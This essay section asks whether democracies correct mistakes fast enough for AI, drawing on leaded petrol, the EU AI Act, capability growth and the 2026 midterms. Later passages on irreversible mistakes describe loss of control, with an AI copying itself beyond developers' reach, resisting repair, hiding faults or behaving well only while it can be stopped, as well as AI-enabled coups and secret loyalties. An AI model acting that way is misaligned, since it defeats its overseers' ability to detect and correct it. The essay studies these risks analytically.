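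By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. Bridbord and Hanson, then in their first jobs at the new Environmental Protection Agency, had to draft a rule to limit it. A lobbyist for a manufacturer offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The federal health department opposed the rule, partly because many of its officials thought lead paint was the real problem. During the oil shortage of 1973, senior officials told the two men that removing lead was politically impossible.

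The EPA first proposed a rule to limit lead in petrol in February 1972. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days to make one. The EPA issued the rule that December. Three judges overturned it in January 1975, and the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. Stricter limits followed in 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98%, largely because of the change in petrol.

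The first federal limit on lead in petrol to survive in court came fifty-three years after leaded petrol was first sold, and the correction took another twenty years to complete. Needleman, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, remarks that it took 2 years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. The correction was also due in large part to a different harm, the severe air pollution that cars were causing in cities. To reduce it, new models from 1975 needed catalytic converters, which lead destroys. Mielke thinks this was why lead came out of petrol. Bridbord and Hanson reply, in effect, that their health rule also reduced the lead burned by older cars, which had no converters.

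Other democracies could learn from the American research, but not all of them acted quickly. New Zealand began reducing lead in petrol in 1986, fourteen years after the EPA's first proposal, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*. Autocracies did not consistently do better. The Soviet Union restricted leaded petrol in several large cities in the 1960s, but China allowed it until 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

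### People without votes

Most of those worst harmed by leaded petrol were children, who could not vote but had parents who could. Foreigners and future generations usually have no voters that close to speak for them. Politicians who harm foreigners lose no votes directly, and those who harm people not yet born will probably die before those people can object.

A minority may have too few votes to influence the government. If 2% of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by four points. That can decide a close election, but it will not worry a government that expects to win by ten. The minority has even less influence if it already votes for the opposition. A minority without enough votes must rely on other people's sympathy, which may depend on prejudice. *Racial attitudes and views of disaster* (2025) found that support for disaster spending was highest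 among Black Americans and lowest among white Americans, and that racial attitudes accounted for much of the gap.

Between 1946 and 1948, researchers from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid without their consent. A few years earlier, the same service had exposed prisoners in Indiana to gonorrhoea, but those men had volunteered and signed consent forms. The US surgeon general reportedly said that researchers could not have done the Guatemalan experiment in the United States.

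The researchers never published the results of these exposures. John Cutler, who ran the experiments, later gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh, where the historian Susan Reverby came across them while studying something else. Free inquiry eventually revealed the experiments, since Reverby needed nobody's permission to read the papers or publish what she found. The US government apologised in October 2010, 64 years after the experiments began, when most of the victims were dead. Survivors and relatives sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in 2012 because American law bars most claims against the government for injuries suffered abroad.

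### Surviving crises without learning from them

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Confidence Trap* (2013) that democracies become complacent because they are good at surviving. In a passage quoted in Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Confidence Trap*, he writes that "the ongoing success of democracy creates the conditions for repeated failures". He examines seven crises, from the end of the First World War to the financial crash of 2008. Carnegie Council's *The Confidence Trap* (2013), an introduction to his talk on the book, summarises his view that democracy is short-sighted but more flexible than any other system. Flexibility gets democracies out of trouble, and people conclude that it will do so again.

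Democracies also produce many false alarms, because politicians and newspapers gain from announcing a crisis. Runciman observed, in a discussion reported in the Institute for Government's *Big Thinkers*, that democracies had muddled through both real and exaggerated crises, so few people asked which had been real. If he is right, democracies correct particular mistakes without getting better at avoiding the next one. They could still correct mistakes better than autocracies do, but their past survival would be a poor reason for confidence about a new danger.

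New Orleans fits his account well. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the city's flood defences by 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents said that repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls should be one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, and engineers had made repairs in between, so the real change in attitudes was probably smaller.

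But democracies do learn some lessons. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress insured deposits, and runs by ordinary depositors became rare. The panic of 2008 broke out mainly among institutions that this insurance did not cover. Runciman's thesis is hard to test because he can cite that panic as another failure, but nobody can count the bank runs that the insurance prevented.

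Another reply to Runciman is that courts, agencies and scientists can correct mistakes while voters are thinking about something else. In 1973 American motorists were queuing for petrol and had little reason to welcome a rule that might make it scarcer. The EPA still issued the rule, because the Clean Air Act gave it the authority, a private group could sue, and unelected judges could order it to decide.

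These institutions depended on voters at an earlier stage. Bridbord and Hanson trace the EPA's creation to the environmental movement of the 1960s, and say that before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect people from such hazards. They also write that removing lead "almost did not happen". The White House budget office might have blocked the rule if its deputy director, John Sawhill, had not supported it. Elected governments can also weaken such institutions. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes recent cuts in federal money for disaster relief and prevention, despite the public support that Gilens and colleagues found.

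### Which AI harms voters would notice

These cases allow only a rough guess about AI, but they suggest that voters would respond most strongly to a sudden accident in their own country. Suppose an AI system that dispatches ambulances fails across a large city, and 40 people die in one night. Reporters could name the dead and the supplier, and politicians would have strong reasons to compensate families and tighten the rules. They might even overreact, as Healy and Malhotra suggest governments may have done with airline security after the attacks of September 2001. Before the accident, though, a mayor who paid for a year of extra testing could expect little thanks unless she publicized it.

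Gradual dependence on AI could cause harm that is hard to notice and measure, as leaded petrol did. If hospitals let AI systems read their scans, radiologists might slowly lose the skill to notice the systems' mistakes, with no single event for the news to report. Once every hospital used the systems, researchers would also struggle to measure the loss because they would have no comparison group. Scientists had the same problem with lead. Nearly all American children once had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so scientists could not identify the effects of lower levels until the phase-out of leaded petrol had begun. Voters would probably respond late, perhaps after an outage left doctors unable to cope. A health agency could act sooner if it had tested radiologists' skills before the systems spread.

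Voters would have less reason to respond to harm abroad, even if they heard about it quickly. Reporters and social media would probably expose an AI experiment on Guatemalan patients much sooner than a historian exposed the 1940s experiment, but the patients would still have no vote in American elections.

Voters would probably respond most weakly to harm that falls on later generations, for example if a government today handed so much of its work to AI systems that its successors could not take that work back. Voters care about their children and grandchildren, and the survey by Gilens and colleagues suggests that many would accept higher taxes to prevent a disaster, but it asked about natural disasters and epidemics, which they had seen before.

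## Whether democratic correction is fast enough for AI

The fifth premise of the error-correction argument is that mistakes with AI stay correctable long enough for democracies to correct them. The United States took about seventy years to get lead out of petrol, but leaded petrol changed very little in that time. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a law may take effect after the systems it was written for have gone out of use.

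### Correction times by channel

Democracies can correct mistakes through several channels, which work at very different speeds. The times below are rough and run from when somebody raises a problem to when there is a result, so full correction takes longer.

| Channel | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Press exposure | Hours to months | In January 2024 reporters exposed phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice a day after New Hampshire voters received them |
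| Company withdrawal | Days to weeks | In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT three days after releasing it |
| Agency order under existing powers | Days to weeks | The US communications regulator announced 18 days after the fake Biden calls that a 1991 law covered AI voices |
| Court order | Days in an emergency, often years for a final judgment | Australian ministers gave up Robodebt's central method nearly three years after newspapers reported its errors |
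| New agency rule | One to several years | The EPA took 22 months to turn its first proposal on leaded petrol into a rule |
| Statute | One to six years or more | Congress received the Take It Down Act, on intimate images posted without consent, in June 2024, and platforms had to comply by May 2026 |
| Election | Up to two years for Congress and four for the president | Americans angry about a mistake in December 2026 must wait until November 2028 |

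The fast channels work when conditions are favourable. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers and wanted to fix it, and the communications regulator already had a suitable law. If a company refuses to withdraw a harmful product and no existing law covers it, correction has to wait for one of the slower channels.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added those rules during the negotiations. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under it from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties, for example with fines, until August 2026,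 five years and three months after the proposal.

The duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, were also due to start in August 2026. But the technical standards companies needed were late, so the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Even the postponement took eight months to become law, and it moved these duties to December 2027, six years and seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

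The AI Act is an extreme case, because it set up a new system of regulation for 27 countries rather than repairing one fault. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare. The negotiators filled the biggest gap in the proposal within about a year of ChatGPT's release, but China had binding rules for chatbots in less than nine months.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

A common measure of AI's progress is the length of the tasks it can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need. METR, which publishes the best-known figures, usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of task length at roughly four months, down from seven. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter success rate of 80% and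 finds similar doubling times of 4 to 4.2 months for METR's software tasks and 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks.

If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years and 4,096-fold in four. Anthropic credits its Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, with tasks of 12 hours. At that rate, tasks would reach 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, after two years and 49,152 hours, or nearly 25 working years, after four. The AI Act took two years just to get from entry into force to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

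The four-year figure depends heavily on the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for its cybersecurity tasks, which would give a 64-fold increase over four years instead of a 4,096-fold one. The result also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic's own examples run from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, a 180-fold increase that is well above its headline rate. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on experts' estimates of how long people would take for most of its tasks. It warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

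Critics also doubt that the tests resemble real work, since most use tasks that a computer can mark. METR's staff acknowledge the difficulty. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new test of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

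OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026 on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like this to argue that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He seems to be right about the level of ability, because a model that manages half of all 12-hour tasks ought to do much better than this on three-hour ones. But the success rate still doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

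Progress may be speeding up. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

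Building a better model in a laboratory does not make a faulty AI system in a hospital harder to withdraw. The pace of AI matters mainly because what regulators learn from one model may not apply to the next, and because new models may spread before anyone understands the old ones' faults. Change is also slower outside the laboratory than inside it. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution.

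### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1920s, for instance, few drivers depended on leaded petrol, but its critics could not measure the harm.

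Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse. Suppose researchers need eighteen months to discover that an AI system is harming hospital patients, and hospitals can no longer manage without the system after three years. That leaves eighteen months to act, which is plenty for an agency with existing powers but too short to pass a law like the AI Act. If hospitals come to depend on the system twice as quickly, regulators have no time left, because researchers still need eighteen months to see how it affects patients.

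Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults would show early and cost little to correct, which is close to Popper's advice about reform. He did not want governments to ban everything whose effects they could not predict.

Governments can also act too early. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a privacy group complained that the new version removed many important requirements on safety and testing. Because the original law never applied to anyone, there is no experience to show whether Colorado corrected a bad law unusually quickly or weakened a good one.

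### The midterms of November 2026

If a mistake comes to light at a random time, Americans wait an average of one year for the next congressional election and two for the next presidential one. People worried about AI were lucky in 2026 because the midterm elections on 3 November followed a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks and a growing backlash against data centres.

Poll results differ on how much AI mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But a Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be accurate, since a voter may care about many issues but vote mainly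 on the cost of living.

Voters were clearer when the question was on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres and related development. Most of these voters were probably not trying to correct mistakes in AI models. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. People can see a data centre, and it may raise their electricity bills, so it is much easier to vote against than a flaw in a model.

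People in the AI industry paid for campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not show that it was more persuasive.

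Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Both groups then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

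The election had some effect on policy before anybody voted. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promoted his state as a centre of AI development, but he announced a halt to new data centre permits as the backlash grew. He lost anyway, to an opponent who called the halt a pause "in name only". A campaign group had found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials responded by shutting down the automatic system that issued them.

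At the federal level, much less had changed a month after the election. Democrats had won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, and they promised to investigate AI companies. But the new Congress would not meet until January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

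Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that any law will have to survive a veto by President Trump, whose administration favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. If too few do, voters who want stricter federal rules may have to wait for a new president in January 2029. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would by then be about 90 times what it was on election day.

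### Faster channels and standing powers

Defenders of democratic correction can reply that most mistakes can be corrected without a new statute or an election, because companies withdraw bad products and regulators enforce existing laws. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information and other changes. The authority could act quickly because the EU had already passed a general privacy law in 2016, when few people expected a product like ChatGPT.

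American states can also act while Congress is deadlocked, unless Congress stops them. A Utah legislator objected to a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But states can be slow too. The same legislator withdrew his own AI safety bill in 2026 and planned to try again next session.

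A legislature can also give officials emergency powers before they need them, so that the slow work of legislating is already done. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two such bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of an advanced model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026.

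Aviation regulators already have powers of this kind. After the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the aircraft, but it only told airlines to change their instructions to pilots. After the second, on 10 March 2019, it grounded the aircraft within three days, two days later than China. Standing powers remove the delay of passing a law, but officials still have to recognise the danger and be willing to upset a powerful company.

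An emergency power for "imminent" catastrophes would also do nothing about gradual harms such as the loss of doctors' skills. And a minister who can shut down a company's AI systems might use the power against a political opponent, so the law would need to provide for prompt court review. Even so, standing powers are the most practical way to deal with AI changing faster than Congress can legislate, because Congress would not have to anticipate each new fault.

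### Slowing AI to match institutions

The remaining possibility is to slow AI down. Employees of AI companies took up this idea in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but their presence alone would not slow development.

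AI progress would have to slow drastically for a legislature to keep up. If task length now doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. To limit growth to eightfold over the five years a law might take to pass, the doubling time would have to rise to twenty months, a fifth of the present pace. A more realistic aim would be a pause of a few months after a serious incident, or before the release of a model that its developers do not understand. Regulators who already had the power to act could use that time well, but a legislature starting from nothing would barely have begun.

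The obvious objection to slowing down is that rivals would not. Anthropic accepts that if one company paused alone, it would mainly change who was in front, and that a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers catch up. It says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and countries took decades to build earlier systems for verifying arms control. A democratic government could compel all the companies under its laws to slow down together, which would solve the problem between OpenAI and Anthropic but not between the United States and China.

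This objection is awkward for people who want democracies to lead in AI on the grounds that they correct their mistakes. A democracy that can never pause for fear of losing its lead will often be unable to correct them. Ben Buchanan's proposal to build a lead and then use it for safety partly avoids the problem. A country that is eight months ahead could take some of that time to find and repair a dangerous fault and still be ahead. But eight months would be too short to wait for a law that took as long to make as the AI Act, and the country's leaders would have to be willing to give up part of a hard-won lead.

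## Mistakes that cannot be reversed

Slowing AI down gives institutions more time, but extra time is useful only while people can still undo the mistake. Tocqueville attached much the same condition to his praise of American democracy in *Democracy in America*, which he wrote after touring the United States in 1831–32. He thought the Americans' great advantage was being able to "commit faults which they may afterward repair". He considered democratic laws "almost always ineffective or inopportune" and thought aristocracies were far better at making laws. In his view, democracies prospered anyway because their laws aimed at the good of more people and because they could fix the bad ones.

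He wrote that this works only in a community that can survive its bad laws while it waits for better ones. In another passage, quoted by Quotewise, he warned that a democracy learns the truth only by experience, and that many nations may "forfeit their existence" before they see the results of their errors. The United States was lucky to have no powerful neighbours that could take advantage of its mistakes.

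If a community gets only one attempt, Tocqueville's comparison favours the aristocracy, because the decision has to be right first time. Modern autocracies are seldom the patient, expert aristocracies he had in mind, and Mao's China certainly wasn't. Still, democracies are not better at avoiding mistakes just because they are better at repairing them.

Trial and error also requires somebody to survive the error. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could learn from that error and revise their calculations. If the 1945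 calculation had been wrong and the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first man-made existential risk. He defines this as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will be wiped out or will permanently lose most of its potential. Humanity as a whole could endure wars, epidemics and Chernobyl, so people learned to cope with them by trial and error. Bostrom thinks the usual approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", cannot work for existential risks. Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form.

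An irreversible mistake can be much smaller than this. But a mistake can kill people and still be reversible in the sense that matters here. Although a government can't bring back the victims of a famine, it can change the policy that starved them and so save others.

### Four kinds of irreversible AI mistake

People would lose control of an AI system if it pursued aims they did not intend and they could no longer stop or retrain it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. A much less powerful system might copy itself to computers that its developers cannot reach. Unlike a stuck valve, such a system could resist repair, and it could also hide the fault, preventing even the first of the four steps.

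Once the weights of a dangerous model are published, nobody can recall the copies. Weights can also get out by accident or theft. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. No catastrophe followed, because an irreversible release does great harm only if the model is dangerous and other people cannot defend themselves. If a published model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals may be able to fix them before attackers exploit them. Hospitals would have much more trouble defending against a model that could design a new virus.

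Dependence becomes irreversible gradually. Suppose an AI system that runs a country's welfare payments does £1 billion of harm a year. Replacing it would cost £2 billion now, but the cost doubles every year as offices close and staff forget how to do the work. A government that acted at once would recover its money in two years. After five years, replacing the system would cost £64 billion, and most governments would put up with the harm.

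Finally, a ruler or small group could use AI to become impossible to remove. Every later mistake could then also be corrected only if those in power allowed it. *Repairable Mistakes*, a commentary on Tocqueville from Knowledge Problem, points out that mistakes stay repairable only while the means of repairing them stay intact.

The philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how AI could remove the usual limits on a dictatorship. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and their officials sometimes rebel. But a government with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at nearly all intellectual work, could have it enforce a constitution and control the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions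 still had the same aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of goals far into the future.

A ruler could turn temporary power into permanent power. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a constant 10% chance of falling in each period will probably have fallen by the end of the seventh. If the chance starts at 10% but halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

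### Correction against irreversibility

A simple model with assumed numbers illustrates how much a democracy's speed helps against mistakes like these. Suppose that correction arrives at random at a constant average rate of *a* per year, and that the mistake becomes irreversible at random at a constant average rate of *m* per year. If the two processes are independent, the chance that correction comes first is *a*/(*a* + *m*). Suppose also that correction takes an average of one year in a democracy and three years in an autocracy, so that *a* is 1 for the democracy and ⅓ for the autocracy.

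| Average time until the mistake is irreversible | Democracy corrects in time | Autocracy corrects in time | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| 5 years | 83% | 63% | 21 |
| 1.7 years | 63% | 37% | 27 |
| 3 months | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 4 days (0.01 year) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7 |

The difference is greatest when *m* is the square root of the product of the two correction rates. Here that is about 0.58 per year, so the mistake becomes irreversible after 1.7 years on average. The speed of correction matters much less at either end of the table. In the last row the democracy fails 99 times in 100, though it is still three times as likely to succeed as the autocracy.

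The result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *m*, so keeping a mistake reversible for longer does as much good as correcting it faster. An autocracy whose mistakes take fifteen years to become irreversible does as well as a democracy whose mistakes take five. If racing to win leads a democracy to use AI in ways that make its mistakes irreversible three times as quickly, it loses its whole advantage over a slower autocracy.

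A country that is likely to correct any one mistake may also be unlikely to correct all of them if there are many. Suppose each country makes ten independent mistakes, each of which takes five years on average to become irreversible. The democracy has a 16% chance of correcting all ten in time, and the autocracy has less than 1%. If any one of the mistakes could be a catastrophe, neither country should rely on correction.

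The model probably overstates how well correction works. Because it assumes constant rates, it gives a legislature some chance of acting on the first day, before the legislature would have heard of the problem. The two processes are also not independent if the mistake hinders correction, as when a ruler uses AI to silence reporters. And a ratio of three to one is higher than some of the historical record supports. Counting from the first clear warning, the Soviet Union took less than twice as long to correct the fault behind Chernobyl as the United States took to correct the one behind Three Mile Island.

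Democracies should therefore have their greatest advantage over autocracies in dealing with dependence on AI, which usually takes years to become irreversible. They have almost no advantage once someone has published dangerous model weights, although they may still be better at limiting the damage. Loss of control could belong anywhere in the table, depending on whether the system gains power over years or days.

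### Superintelligence and coups

On the most pessimistic view, superintelligence would end democracy even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its operators wanted. Democracies survive partly because no person or group can overpower everybody else. Suppose the head of a national superintelligence programme refuses to give up control of the system. Congress can pass a law and the president can send the army, but someone whose AI can defeat the army can ignore both. Elections would continue only as long as that person allowed them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) treats the amount of power such a system confers as the basic danger, and thinks it matters much less whether a person or the system itself wields that power.

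This view assumes that one system will get far ahead of the others. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive. If progress is slower and many organisations have comparable systems, no single newcomer could defeat the rest combined. But distributing powerful AI that widely would give dangerous abilities to many more people.

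Developers could instead build a superintelligence to protect democratic government and disobey anyone who tried to overthrow it, including themselves. It would have to resist attempts to change that aim. If its developers had described democracy badly, perhaps by treating a legitimate constitutional reform as a coup, nobody could correct the mistake.

Someone could also seize power using AI well short of superintelligence. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses this danger. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were reluctant to use force. Legislators climbed over fences to get in and voted against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. Democracies rarely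 correct mistakes so quickly, but robots built to obey the president would have used force if ordered to.

MacAskill, in *How to make the future better*, picks out three dangers from their analysis. AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader rather than to an institution, they could have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy or cyberwarfare. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, summarises the forms a coup could take. Plotters could subvert the existing army, a private group could build its own armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

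An elected leader is the most awkward case for people who rely on democratic correction, because he would start with legal authority and could present each step as ordinary government. But he would probably need years, which would give courts, reporters and the opposition time to object. They could not object to a secret loyalty that they did not know about.

A precaution against one irreversible mistake can make another more likely. A company that keeps a dangerous model's weights private avoids an irreversible release, but it leaves a few people with abilities that nobody else has. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* raises this worry about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. It also describes how someone with strong enough cyber capabilities could disable or take over many autonomous weapons at once during a constitutional crisis. This would be possible only after armies had come to rely on such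 weapons, so a legislature could reduce the danger by restricting them now.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to check their systems for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want several independent institutions to share access to the most capable systems. These proposals are sensible, but they have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup.

### Whether people act on warnings

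Defenders of democratic correction can reply that a catastrophe will rarely be the first sign of trouble. If smaller failures come first, the country can start correcting the fault before anything irreversible happens. On the assumptions used above, a clear warning two years before the point of no return would give the democracy an 86% chance of acting in time and the autocracy a 49% chance.

American drug law is an encouraging precedent. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about 100 people. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1960 a federal official, Frances Kelsey, used this requirement to hold back thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept asking for more evidence until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Thousands of affected children were born in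 West Germany, which had no comparable law, and very few in the United States.

Both countries were democracies, and East Germany, which was not a democracy, also refused to approve thalidomide. Having an official who could block a drug before it was sold seems to have mattered more than having elections or newspapers. But the United States had created that power in response to a smaller disaster, so its democratic government did learn from the earlier harm.

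People have ignored or underrated many other warnings, such as the near-accident at Davis-Besse and the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers into setting up a direct line between their leaders and banning nuclear tests above ground. But they went on building weapons, and the world's stockpile had more than doubled by 1986.

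Bostrom's other example concerns published research, which is as hard to take back as a model's weights. Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work in 2001, although others suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. In response to this warning, the US government announced an advisory board for such research in 2004, but the board had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 it asked two teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets to leave out important details. It reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, and both papers soon appeared in full.

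Such cases probably exaggerate how often people ignore warnings, because when people heed a warning there is no disaster for historians to explain. They still suggest that a warning is more effective when the smaller failure has visible victims and somebody has the authority to act on it. An AI system that tries to deceive its testers in a laboratory has no victims, and in most countries no official has clear authority to stop its development.

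The smaller failures may also never come. An AI system might behave well while people can stop it and misbehave only once they cannot. Researchers would then have to rely on argument, and Nielsen gives three reasons why argument alone is unlikely to persuade people. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding that route does not take superhuman intelligence. An argument strong enough to convince everyone would lead them to prevent the disaster. And anyone who works out a detailed scenario has good reason not to publish it.

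### Staged release

Developers can also try to keep mistakes reversible by releasing AI in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model it feared people would misuse. It published the weights of the smallest version in February and of progressively larger ones until November. It looked for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of any. OpenAI could not take back any version, but it learned something from each about the risks of the next.

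That August, however, two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original. If others can soon build the same model, a single cautious developer can delay an irreversible release but not prevent it. Staging the release also doesn't limit what a model might do inside the company beforehand. For that, the company would have to introduce the model in stages internally too, for example by giving it control of a few unimportant computers before giving it access to the code for its successors.

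### Caution before the event

Some mistakes with AI cannot be reversed, so democracies cannot safely rely on correcting every mistake afterwards. Democratic institutions are still useful, because people can criticise a plan before anyone carries it out. Scientists can dispute a company's safety tests before it publishes a model's weights, and legislators can ask how a hospital would manage without an AI system before the hospital buys it. *The precipice* argues more generally for a culture of rigorous debate, on the grounds that it helps true ideas to spread. Physicists worked in secret when they calculated that the atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so no outsider could have pointed out an error they had all missed.

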